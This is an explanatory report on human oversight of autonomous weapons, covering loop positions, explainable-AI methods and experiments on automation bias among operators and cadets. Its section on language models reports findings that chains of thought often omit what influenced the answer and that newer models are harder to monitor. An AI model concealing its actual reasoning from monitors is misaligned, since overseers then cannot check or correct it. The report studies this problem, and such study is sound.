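# Human oversight of autonomous weapons and the limits of explanation as a safeguard

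## What do in, on and off the loop mean, and what counts as an explanation?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades, chiefly against missiles, aircraft and radars. Diplomats have met since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty, to discuss how much control people must keep over them. Machine learning has made this question harder, because software that learns to recognise targets from examples often works in ways that neither its users nor its makers understand. People who don't understand how a machine works may struggle to judge when to stop it.

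One proposed safeguard is to build systems that show people why they produced a given output, so that those people know better when to approve an attack and when to halt it. *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the United States Department of Defense both list explainability as important to the responsible use of these weapons. How much an explanation can do depends on what the person near the weapon can still do. It also depends on what "explanation" means, and writers on the subject use most of the key terms in more than one sense.

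### What makes a weapon autonomous

The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) defines an autonomous weapon by its "critical functions" of selecting a target (which includes searching, detecting, identifying and tracking) and attacking it. A weapon that can do both without a person is autonomous even if a person drives the vehicle that carries it, whereas an armed drone that flies itself is not autonomous in this sense if its crew picks every target. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, quoted in *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), applies the same test of whether a system "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". *Meaningful Human Command* also notes that no definition is universally accepted and that most of the literature treats autonomy as a spectrum.

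Autonomy changes how much the user knows at launch. The crew of a remotely piloted drone chooses a particular truck, while the user of an autonomous weapon supplies only a target profile, a general description of the kind of thing to attack. Something in the environment then triggers the weapon, so the user does not know exactly what it will strike, or when, or where. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) call this the core problem in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

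The definition does not require artificial intelligence. An anti-radiation missile homes in on the radio signals of a radar station or a jammer. A close-in weapon system, the fast-firing gun that many warships carry as their last defence against missiles, relies mainly on the speed and heading of approaching objects. Wood points out that weapons like these have served for decades and usually contain no AI. A 2017 SIPRI survey, cited by the ICRC, found 154 weapon systems with autonomy in some part of targeting, 49 of which met the ICRC's definition. The survey does not claim to be complete, and its count is a poor guide to what armies field today, but it shows that dozens of weapons met the definition before neural networks came into use in such systems.

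The same definition covers a loitering drone whose neural network has learned to recognise tanks from photographs. Some researchers think this is too broad. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) objects that treaties and deployment norms don't distinguish conventional autonomous weapons from those built on modern AI, and argues that the AI-powered ones need distinct treatment. The ICRC groups them together because the user doesn't know the particular target, whether a simple rule or a neural network picks it. That seems right, but the difference matters a great deal for explanation, because the targeting rule of an anti-radiation missile fits on a page of the manual, while nobody can write down the rule that a large neural network has learned.

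### Software that only advises

A decision-support system recommends targets or actions but applies no force itself. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces such systems to the 1970s, when they ran on elaborate hand-built decision trees. Developers now train them on data instead. Some systems assemble intelligence. MetaConstellation, from the American company Palantir, combines satellite images, radar, ship-tracking signals and social media posts, and Palantir claims that users can ask it questions in plain English. Other systems nominate targets. SIPRI's survey counted 50 systems that recognise targets automatically but leave the decision to attack to a person.

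A system that only advises a person can differ little in its engineering from one that attacks by itself. The ICRC describes "sentry" weapons, which some countries place along borders. They select human targets by themselves but need a person's authorisation to fire, and manufacturers have offered versions that do not. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, give an example in which this difference decides whether a man is attacked. A security service uses a recognition program whose workings nobody can inspect, and the program flags the man as a threat. An officer looks at the video, sees that he is unarmed, and nothing further happens. If the same program were part of an autonomous weapon, it would make the same mistake for the same hidden reason, and the weapon would attack him.

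### Three positions for a person

Military usage classifies human involvement by its relation to a "loop", the cycle from detecting something to firing at it. Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, sets out the standard terms. A person is in the loop when they take a direct part in each engagement decision, usually by approving it before the weapon fires. A person is on the loop when the system engages without needing approval but the person watches and can override it. People are off the loop, or out of it, when nobody can guide or stop the system after launch.

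The same gun, radar and software can operate with a person in, on or off the loop. In a simplified example (real consoles differ), a warship has a gun that defends it against incoming missiles. Its radar picks up an object closing fast, and the software compares the object's speed and heading with a threat profile, classes it as a missile and works out where to aim. In the first setting, the gun waits while a sailor looks at the track and decides whether to press the key that fires it, so she is in the loop. In the second, the gun fires as soon as the object meets the profile, while the sailor watches the screen with a hand near the switch that holds fire, so she is on the loop. In the third case, the crew has switched the gun to automatic and abandoned the control room because of a fire. Nobody can now stop an engagement, so everyone is off the loop.

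The three labels describe how a weapon is used rather than what type of machine it is, although some machines allow only one mode. A missile without a data link, for example, is off the loop from the moment it leaves the launcher. A navy that says it keeps a person in the loop is therefore describing a setting, which a captain under attack may have good reason to change. Nearly all the autonomous weapons that the ICRC surveyed in 2019 had a human supervisor in real time, and in many cases the supervisor could verify a target before the attack.

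The mode can also change during a mission. Wood and colleagues discuss "last mile targeting", in which software takes over the final approach, for instance because a drone has lost contact with its operator. In that case, a person is in the loop only until the link fails.

An operator's official position can also overstate her actual control. According to the ICRC, an operator supervising from on the loop needs continuous awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene and a physical means of doing so. If a missile will arrive before a sailor can understand her screen, she is in fact off the loop, even though the regulations place her on it.

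Whether a person is in the loop also depends on which decision they make. The captain who orders the gun to automatic has made a serious choice, and perhaps a good one, but it covers every engagement that follows and puts nobody in the loop for any one of them. While the gun waits for the sailor's key, it works much like a decision-support system. It still counts as an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition, because that definition concerns what the weapon *can* do.

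### Opacity and explanation

An opaque system, or "black box", is one whose path from input to output its users, and sometimes its makers, cannot follow. Wood and Rebera distinguish opacity in practice from opacity in principle. A system is opaque in practice when somebody could follow it but the people concerned cannot. This can happen because they lack the training, because the model has too many connections for anyone to trace, or because developers release the next version before reviewers have finished with the current one. A system is opaque in principle when no human can understand it, including its developers. Wood and Rebera hold that virtually every machine-learning system trained on large datasets is opaque in both ways.

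Wood and Rebera, following the scholar Jenna Burrell, point out that how opaque a system is in practice depends on who is trying to understand it. The code of the ship's gun may be clear to the contractor who wrote it but incomprehensible to the sailor, so calling a weapon "explainable" means very little without specifying to whom.

An explanation here means an account of a system's behaviour that makes it more intelligible to some person. Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that tries to produce such accounts for systems that would otherwise be opaque, and much of its early prominence came from projects of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a study of transparency in military AI, Marijan (2025) distinguishes interpretability from explainability, though many people use the terms interchangeably. On her account, interpretability concerns whether a system's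 operators understand how the model functions and the reasoning behind particular decisions, while explainability concerns a technical account of how the system arrives at its decisions, clear enough to be useful without reproducing every calculation.

Explanations are meant to make AI understandable. Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), summarizes the common demand that AI should do what people expect of it, and for intelligible reasons. Understanding is something a person has, and an explanation is neither sufficient nor necessary for it. An operator can receive an explanation and still not understand the weapon, or she can come to understand it quite well through months of training even though it has never displayed a reason for what it does.

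An explanation can also be unfaithful, meaning that it tells a plausible story about the output instead of reporting what actually produced it. On a screen, it can look the same as a faithful one. The risk arises because some XAI techniques build a second, simpler model that imitates the opaque one, and then explain the imitation. Marijan notes that such methods yield approximations, and she cites scholars who call the result "ersatz understanding". A person deciding whether to fire has no quick way to tell how close the approximation is.

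### Two kinds of predictability

Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, define predictability as the degree to which one can say what an AI system will do. This includes wrong outcomes as well as right ones. A sensor that always fails in fog is predictable in fog, and a commander who knows about the failure can plan for it.

Holland Michel distinguishes two kinds of predictability. Technical predictability is how consistently a system performs its function under given conditions. Operational predictability is how well its users can foresee what it will do in the situation it actually encounters. He gives the example, which Wood quotes, of a drone that maps a network of tunnels by itself. The drone may be highly predictable technically because it responds to each kind of obstacle the same way every time. But the soldiers who send it in do not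 know what is in the tunnels, so they cannot foresee exactly what it will do. Holland Michel concludes that every autonomous system is operationally unpredictable to some extent.

Wood accepts the description but doubts that it should cause much concern. The same description fits soldiers whom a commander sends into a tunnel, and nobody calls them unpredictable because of it. Wood argues that a better test is whether we can say what the system will do if it encounters a particular situation. That test works for the drone, which only makes maps. It is less reassuring for a weapon, because someone must also judge how likely each situation is and whether civilians will be nearby.

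The ICRC divides predictability differently, into a narrow and a broad sense. In the narrow sense, it means knowing the process by which a system carries out its task. In the broad sense, it means knowing the outcome of using the system in particular circumstances, which is close to Holland Michel's operational predictability. The narrow sense conflates knowing how a mechanism works with knowing that it will respond the same way each time.

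Distinguishing predictability from explanation matters because a system can be predictable without anyone having an explanation of it. A handler who has trained with a military dog for two years knows what it will do when it smells explosives and in which conditions it becomes unreliable, but cannot explain what goes on in its brain. Wood uses animals in combat roles as a model for opaque AI because a human partner can reliably predict their behaviour without a full explanation of it.

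The anti-personnel landmine, which the ICRC discusses in detail, is the reverse case. Its mechanism is simple and fully known. The mine explodes when anything above a certain weight presses on it, and a well-made one does so every time. But the soldier who lays it doesn't know who will step on it or when. Mines harmed civilians so indiscriminately that states agreed to a ban in 1997. The ICRC finds the same pattern in loitering weapons that target radars. The user knows exactly which signature triggers an attack, but not which radar will emit it or who will be nearby. A better explanation of the weapon would not help, because the user lacks information about its surroundings.

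### Who needs an explanation, and when

Because opacity depends on the person, the value of removing it does too. A designer can spend a week finding out why a recogniser confuses buses with trucks, while a sailor at a console may have only seconds. The table shows what different people would want from an explanation and when.

| Who | When | What the explanation has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | Before use, and again after a failure | Which features of the data drive the output, and what to change |
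| Tester | Before use | Under which conditions good test results stop holding |
| Commander | Before use | Whether the weapon suits this place and task, and what limits to set |
| Operator | During use, if in or on the loop | Whether this object is a proper target, in time to approve or veto |
| Investigator | After use | Whether the machine, its settings or a person caused the outcome |

Wood thinks the benefits of explanation go mostly to designers and to the engineers who trace faults after a failure. In Wood's view, combatants gain much less, because they work under time pressure and are best served by close familiarity with one particular system. When people are off the loop, the operator's row in the table is empty because nobody is there to read an explanation during the attack, though one may still be useful before launch or after impact.

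How much a commander must understand is less settled. Marijan asks whether a commander needs to know how each node of a network connects to the others, or whether a shallower understanding would do, and for which uses. The Pentagon's 2023 directive, which Wood quotes, sets a fairly modest standard. Autonomous weapons must be "readily understandable to trained operators", give transparent feedback on their status, and come with clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A weapon could meet all these requirements without ever giving a reason for choosing a target. Marijan also draws attention to people outside the armed forces who might want to examine a system. Military secrecy usually prevents them from doing so, however explainable the system is.

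### The phrase "meaningful human control"

Much of the debate about these weapons uses the slogan "meaningful human control", which is older than most of the work on explanation. Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, coined it in 2013, when he called on the UK government to regulate autonomous weapons and asked for such control "over individual attacks". He left its meaning largely open. Wood notes that five years later two philosophers wrote that policy-makers and designers still had no detailed theory of it. Diplomats meanwhile tried many variants. Boulanin and colleagues list combinations of "appropriate", "sufficient" or "adequate" with human judgement, involvement, supervision and other terms. By 2025 the expert group in Geneva had adopted "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Wood thinks this was probably because some states had come to find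 the older wording too political, and he sees no change in the underlying idea.

Whether a weapon is under "meaningful human control" is a separate question from whether a human is in, on or off the loop. A sailor can press the key for every shot and still know too little about the gun, or about what is in the area, to control it meaningfully. Wood also argues that a weapon nobody can recall may be under meaningful control if its user set tight enough limits before launch. Some early advocates of the phrase could not accept this, and Wood reads several of their formulations as disguised bans.

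## What can an explanation show a person who must approve each strike?

An explanation has its best chance of preventing a mistake when a person must approve each strike, because that person can still refuse. Suppose a drone films a road at dusk. Software compares the shapes in the video with patterns it learned in training, draws a box around a parked vehicle, labels it a rocket launcher and nominates it as a target. Next to the box, the screen shows an explanation, perhaps a patch of colour over the part of the picture that most influenced the label. The officer on duty consults any other evidence she has, such as video from another aircraft, an intercepted call or a report from troops nearby, and then approves or refuses the strike.

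The explanation shows how the software used the video. If the patch of colour lies on a shadow beside the vehicle, she has a good reason to doubt the label. But the explanation comes from the same video as the nomination, so it adds no new information about the road. If the drone has recorded the wrong coordinates, the explanation won't reveal that. And if the software correctly recognised a launcher but didn't check for people, no explanation of how it works will reveal the family asleep next door.

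Her other evidence can expose all of these problems, provided it is independent. The officer in Wood and Rebera's example, who saw on video that a flagged man was unarmed, needed no explanation to overrule the program. Independent evidence is harder to get at a distance. Puscas (2022) points out in the UNIDIR study *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* that a remote operator's whole sensory connection with the machine passes through an interface. An officer who checks a nomination by looking again at the same dim footage may repeat the software's mistake.

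### Revealing and reassuring explanations

An explanation is useful to the reviewer only if it helps her tell the machine's wrong target nominations from its right ones. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 nominations are wrong. Without explanations, she rejects 30% of the wrong nominations and 5% of the right ones, so she approves 70 errors. If explanations expose faulty grounds often enough for her to reject 60% of the wrong nominations, she approves 40 errors. If they make every nomination look well founded, she rejects only 15% of the wrong ones and 2% of the right ones, and approves 85 errors.

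| | No explanation | Revealing explanation | Reassuring explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong nominations approved | 70 | 40 | 85 |
| Right nominations rejected | 45 | 45 | 18 |
| Correct decisions out of 1,000 | 885 | 915 | 897 |

In the last row, the reviewer makes more correct decisions with the reassuring explanation than she did unaided, because most nominations are right and she now approves nearly all of those. An evaluator who scored only overall accuracy would count the explanation as a success, although 15 more wrong strikes go ahead.

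Signal detection theory, a standard tool for analysing such judgements, avoids the trap. It measures how well a person tells two groups apart, separately from how ready she is to reject anything at all. The usual measure is

d′ = z(share of wrong nominations rejected) − z(share of right nominations rejected),

where z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. In the example, d′ is about 1.1 without an explanation, 1.9 with the revealing one and 1.0 with the reassuring one. The reassuring explanation has left her slightly worse at telling good nominations from bad and much readier to approve both. Only experiments with real reviewers can establish which effect a given explanation has, but the way the methods work already gives some grounds for worry.

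DARPA had users like this officer in mind when it ran its Explainable AI programme from 2017 to 2021. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program* (Gunning and Aha) states that the goal required more explainable models, effective interfaces for presenting the explanations, and an understanding of what people need psychologically from an explanation. Gunning's 2017 progress report, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, lists questions that users have about such systems, including "Why did you do that?", "Why not something else?" and "When do you fail?" The officer most needs an answer to "When do you fail?", but most explanation methods answer "Why did you do that?" and leave her to infer whether she is looking at a failure.

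### Explaining pictures and data

A heatmap, or saliency map, colours the parts of an image that most affected the network's output. One method covers small patches of the image in turn and records how far the score for "rocket launcher" drops. Others use the network's internal connections to calculate how sensitive the score is to each pixel.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, gives the best-known example of what heatmaps leave out in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She shows a photograph of a dog next to two heatmaps, one marking the evidence for a Siberian husky and the other the evidence for a transverse flute. The two maps look essentially the same. A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the network's output, but not how the network used them. Heatmaps also tend to highlight edges whatever the label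 is, so they could look equally convincing for a network that was always wrong. Rudin complains that researchers usually publish only the map for the correct label, which hides the problem.

Wood applies the example to weapons. A combatant who has seen a system perform well many times may come to treat its heatmaps as something like justifications, and then miss a flawed one. For the officer watching the road, a patch of colour on the vehicle is weak evidence that the system has labelled it correctly, since the heatmap for "timber lorry" might look the same. A patch on the shadow is much stronger evidence that something has gone wrong. Heatmaps can therefore expose some bad nominations but do little to confirm good ones. An interface could also show the heatmap for the next most likely label, and if the two matched, she would know that they couldn't help her choose between the labels.

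Feature attributions do a similar job for data in named columns. The officer might see that "stationary for six hours" added 0.2 to the score and "close to a known launch site" added 0.4. LIME, a widely used method, makes many slightly altered copies of the input, records the opaque model's output for each, and fits a simple formula to the results. SHAP, the main alternative, divides the score among the features using a rule from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players. Both methods give a single number per feature, which doesn't show how the features worked in combination.

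A simple formula can also reproduce a model's output while relying on different features from the model itself. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether defendants will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS depends on race only through its correlation with things like age and criminal history. The same could happen in targeting. If trucks with warm engines mostly move at night, the time of day might appear in an attribution as the reason for an output, even though the software had responded to the heat.

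Rudin goes further and argues that such explanations must sometimes be wrong, because one that always matched the opaque model would make the model unnecessary. If an explanation agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which, so she can trust neither the explanation nor the model. This conclusion seems too strong, since people find fallible guides useful. It matters most where the explanation fails. In the example of 1,000 nominations, an approximation that fits nine cases in ten could at worst fail on the very 100 that are wrong. That risk is real, because an unusual input can mislead both the model and the approximation.

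A counterfactual explanation identifies a small change to the input that would have altered the output. A program searches for inputs close to the real one until it finds one with a different label, then reports the difference, for example "without the long tube on its bed, this vehicle would have counted as a civilian truck". The officer can then check whether the tube is there. However, many changes might have flipped the label, and the program shows only one or two. The change may also be impossible. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier method for generating counterfactuals produced medically inconsistent patients when applied to breast cancer records. A counterfactual also shows where the software's boundary between launchers and trucks lies, but not whether that boundary is correct.

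The software can also show the officer similar past cases by retrieving the training images that its network represents as most like the new one, together with their labels. She can compare the images herself, and if the five nearest "launchers" all have a feature that this vehicle lacks, she has grounds to refuse. But the display doesn't show which features make the network treat the images as alike, and some of the old labels may be wrong. The search also returns five images even when the vehicle resembles nothing in the training data.

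### Models that need no separate explanation

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should rely on inherently interpretable models rather than explanations of opaque ones. A person can follow the calculation in an interpretable model, such as a short list of if-then rules, so no separate explanation is needed that might misrepresent it. She reports that a three-rule model using only age and the number of past crimes predicts new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. In her work on failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms on the same data differed by at most 1%. Interpreting the results and correcting the data improved performance more than changing the algorithm did.

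This evidence contradicts an assumption behind DARPA's programme, that the most accurate methods are the least explainable. The agency's call for proposals included a chart of this relationship, but Rudin objects that the chart was not based on data and that its axes had no units. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) repeats her proposal that nobody should use an opaque model for a decision that deeply affects lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. It adds that this rule would probably keep opaque models out of almost all high-stakes decisions.

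How well Rudin's argument applies to weapons depends on the sensor. A ship's gun that classes objects by speed and heading already uses an interpretable rule, and most of Rudin's evidence comes from this kind of data, where each column means something to a person. The argument is harder to apply to drone video. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there, although she holds that designers can build some forms of it into vision models without losing accuracy. A commander could reasonably insist on an interpretable model for radar tracks, but whether the same is true for video remains unsettled.

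Interpretable models also make it easier to combine the machine's output with other evidence. COMPAS scores don't include the seriousness of the current crime, so judges must account for that themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know this. The officer has the same problem if she knows that the vehicle is parked near a launch site, which should increase her confidence only if the software hasn't already used that fact. She can check this if the model is a short list of rules, but if the model is opaque, she may count the same fact twice.

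### Reasons written by language models

A language model can explain its answer in fluent prose, either in a chain of thought, which it generates on the way to the answer, or in a self-explanation, which it generates on request. Neither is guaranteed to describe the computation that produced the answer.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways a chain of thought can be unfaithful. The model may have settled on its answer before writing the text, which then only justifies it. The model may need the extra computation that comes with writing the text, even though the words don't reflect that computation. Or the choice and order of words may carry content that a human reader cannot see. Each of these failures needs its own test.

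One common test plants a hint in the question and checks whether the reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 openly available reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions with hints such as an expert's supposed opinion. When a hint changed the answer, the chain of thought acknowledged its influence in 39.7% of cases for the worst model and 89.9% for the best. The rate was only 53.9% for hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with people. Military queries may contain similar hints, such as when an analyst includes the answer that her commander expects.

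The text that users see may omit influences that appear in the model's reasoning. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined 10,506 cases in which a model had followed a misleading hint. In 55.4% of them, words connected with the hint appeared in the model's reasoning but not in its visible answer, and in another 11.8% they appeared in neither. The method is crude because it searches for keywords such as "professor" and "leaked". It misses paraphrases, and a word like "pattern" can turn up by chance in reasoning that runs to thousands of words. The length of the reasoning probably accounts for part of the gap, but it is unlikely to explain the result for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, where none of the 819 visible answers contained a keyword.

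Mayne and colleagues present more encouraging results. They asked 18 models to make yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain them. Other models then tried to predict what the first model would answer about a similar patient, with and without the explanation. The researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

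For example, if accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 points, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, and their own explanations were more useful than those written for them by other models, even stronger ones. The explanations therefore contain information about how a model behaves.

However, depending on the model, 5–15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car drive on into four men and swerving into four women. It chose to drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. Anyone who had relied on the stated principle would have predicted that it would drive on again. The study also used language models as readers and tested whether explanations help them predict a model's answers. An officer needs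 to know whether the answer in front of her is right. A faithful explanation of a bad nomination helps her only if she can recognise that the grounds are bad.

A second model could perhaps check the first model's reasons for the person approving each strike. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes a small test of this, in which models that had taken blatantly illogical shortcuts were asked, in separate sessions, to look for illogical steps in their own work. The paper reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged all 13 of its confirmed shortcuts, but also 40 of the other 56 questions. A checker like this would flag wrong nominations along with so many right ones that the person would struggle to tell them apart.

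*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model's outputs and self-explanations can both vary between runs with the same input, so one run is poor evidence that an explanation is faithful. Two officers who ask the same model about the same vehicle could receive different justifications for attacking it.

Newer models have not clearly improved matters. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI found "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" in GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and that the model was better able to control what its reasoning contains. Anthropic's internal tests still find unfaithful reasoning, though less of it in its more powerful models. Google DeepMind describes Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning as legible but harder to monitor than that of earlier models. None of the three companies publishes results for a full set of faithfulness tests, and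 most of what they publish comes from private evaluations that outsiders cannot easily repeat. An armed force that bought such a model would have to run its own tests on its own kind of task.

### The dilemma of detail

Even if an explanation were faithful, the officer would still have to read it. Wood argues that short and full explanations both have problems. A short one omits many of the subtle factors behind a nomination, and these may include the one the software got wrong. A full one lists a great many factors and weightings, and may make sense only to someone who knows how engineers built and trained the system. Combat leaves little time for reading, and Wood doubts that armies can reasonably expect soldiers to be computer scientists. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, an officer with 20 seconds can read about 80 words. The hidden reasoning in Young's experiments would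 take her many minutes to read.

The dilemma is less severe when there is more time. A staff planning an attack on a fixed site over several days can read a long explanation, question the analysts who supplied the data and order another reconnaissance flight. A crew that has found a launcher about to fire does not have time to do any of this.

Designers can also make better use of the seconds available, and Wood concedes that they may eventually solve many of these problems. An interface might present one line first and keep the details a click away, or show only what is unusual about this nomination compared with previous ones. But someone has to choose what goes in the first line, and that choice may hide the factor that matters. Puscas warns that dashboards meant to make AI transparent add complexities of their own, which can compromise human control. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and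 Bad Mental Models* (2021), written by some of the participants in DARPA's programme, describes how hard it was to design explanations for people who are not AI experts, and to find reasonable quantitative measures of whether the explanations helped.

A confidence display may help the officer more than a reason would. It estimates how likely each nomination is to be right. If the figures are well calibrated, about 90% of the nominations marked "90%" will be right. Suppose the software in the earlier example marks 200 of its 1,000 nominations as doubtful, and 70 of the 100 errors are among them. The error rate is then 35% in the doubtful group and under 4% in the rest, so she knows which nominations to check most carefully. But developers calibrate these figures on test data. In a new landscape, or against an enemy who disguises his vehicles, the network can give wrong nominations high confidence,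 and the display will then steer her attention away from them.

Training can help with this, because an officer who has worked with one system for months may learn which of its explanations to distrust. Wood fears that good explanations will undermine this training by creating the impression that anyone with general experience can operate any system. To learn which explanations go with errors, the officer also has to find out which nominations were wrong. Exercises with known targets can teach her that, but in war she may find out late or never. Puscas notes that if the software keeps learning after she has trained on it, she will need further training to keep her understanding of it accurate.

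## Do explanations help human approvers catch the machine's errors?

An officer who must approve each strike can refuse a bad nomination, but whether she does depends on how people respond to advice from a machine. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to rely on a machine's recommendation, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, such as by approving a strike on a timber lorry that the software has labelled a rocket launcher. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. For example, an officer may assume that nobody is near the target because the software flagged nobody. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement despite evidence that the machine does better.

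Most experiments on military-style tasks have given people a machine's recommendations without explanations. They show how often people miss the machine's errors without that help, which is the baseline that explanations have to improve on.

### Giving way to a machine

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's by a few visible features. After five practice rounds, they judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right, whether it came from an AI or a human analyst, and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still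 in testing.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. The advice was random, so it contradicted them about half the time. If few of them switched when the adviser agreed, they switched in nearly half of the disagreements. They also switched for human advisers, and the human analyst with extensive testing and training persuaded them most often, so some of what looks like deference to machines is an ordinary willingness to take advice.

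The study's best-known finding concerns background knowledge. After advice from an AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched their answers 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with somewhat more and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn explain this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. However, these rates combine switches to right answers with switches to wrong ones, so they don't show which group most often followed the AI into error. A more informative result about errors comes from people who had done badly during practice. Among those with little background in AI, only about half of the switches were corrections, compared with nearly 70% among those with the most background.

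Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much stronger deference in a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight aerial photographs in succession, for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol marking each one as enemy or civilian. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot agreed or disagreed at random. Beforehand, the researchers showed participants pictures of children and of drone strike damage, and asked them to treat the task as seriously as they could.

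| | 135 students, in a laboratory | 423 adults, online |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the robot's opinion | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The reversal rates include both people who were wrong at first and people who were right. But accuracy fell sharply after the robot disagreed, so participants must have changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. They did so even though the robot had told them that it could make mistakes. Still, people who had been right at first were less likely to reverse than those who had been wrong. In the laboratory, people who kept their first judgement had also been more confident, rating their confidence at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 49 for those who reversed.

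These participants had no way to check because the symbol had vanished, leaving them with a faint memory and a machine that seemed more reliable. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task does not resemble real military procedures for identifying threats, but an approver whose only evidence is what the system displays would be in a similar position. The study suggests that her right to refuse would then achieve little.

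### Do cadets do better?

Future officers might do better than students and online volunteers. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the aircraft experiment with 236 US Army cadets at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to verify the answer, the cadets followed wrong advice from the AI less often. After adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, the researchers estimated the rate at 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4–12.1%) and 18.2% for the comparison group (15.0–21.3%).

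The authors suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it. The two groups differed in many other ways. The cadets volunteered three years later, after chatbots had become familiar, and were much better at recognising the aircraft, scoring 77% in practice. The public scored 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and people who are guessing have little reason to resist advice. The gap remains after a statistical adjustment that includes practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

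The study also reports that cadets rejected right advice about as often as the public did, in 44.4% of rounds against 45.1%. The authors conclude that whatever protects cadets from automation bias does not protect them from algorithm aversion, but the number of rounds casts doubt on this. The paper describes an analysis of rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant, yet the 1,592 rounds for the public and 516 for the cadets nearly match the totals for all easier rounds with AI advice. The figures therefore seem to include rounds in which the participant was already right, the AI agreed and there was nothing to change. If so, they are weak evidence about aversion. The rates for wrong advice would also understate deference, because they would include rounds in which the participant had already made the same mistake as the AI.

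Cadets switched almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, while the public hardly responded to this description. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of justified confidence, meaning trust that matches a system's proven reliability. Officers should generally trust a tested system more than an untested one, but the "tested" adviser in this experiment was no more accurate than the other, so the cadets were responding to an empty assurance. An approver who has heard that her targeting software passed rigorous trials could make the same mistake if the trials took place in a different landscape or against a different enemy.

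*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, an Australian Army study by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, found no significant effect of machine advice. In 2024, the researchers showed officer cadets short films from the viewpoint of a gunner protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. A figure emerged and produced a rifle, handgun, camera or phone, and the cadets had to shoot or hold fire. Some films carried a correct label of the kind image-recognition software provides, some an incorrect label and some none. The labels did not significantly influence the decisions of the first 54 cadets. The researchers suspected that the picture was too clear for labels to matter, so they darkened and blurred the films for another 27 cadets, but again found no significant effect.

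Many cadets said that they stopped trusting the labels once they noticed a mistake. Each film lasted about 20 seconds, which gave them time to judge by eye. In Holbrook's experiments, by contrast, people could not see the evidence again and never learned whether the robot had been right. Given these differences, it is unsurprising that Holbrook's experiments found strong deference and the cadet study found none.

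A sample this small can also miss a real effect. For one of the blurred films, cadets' rate of correct decisions, as estimated with a statistical model, was 87% with a wrong label, 90% with a correct label and 70% with no label. These differences are large enough to matter in combat, but they could be due to chance.

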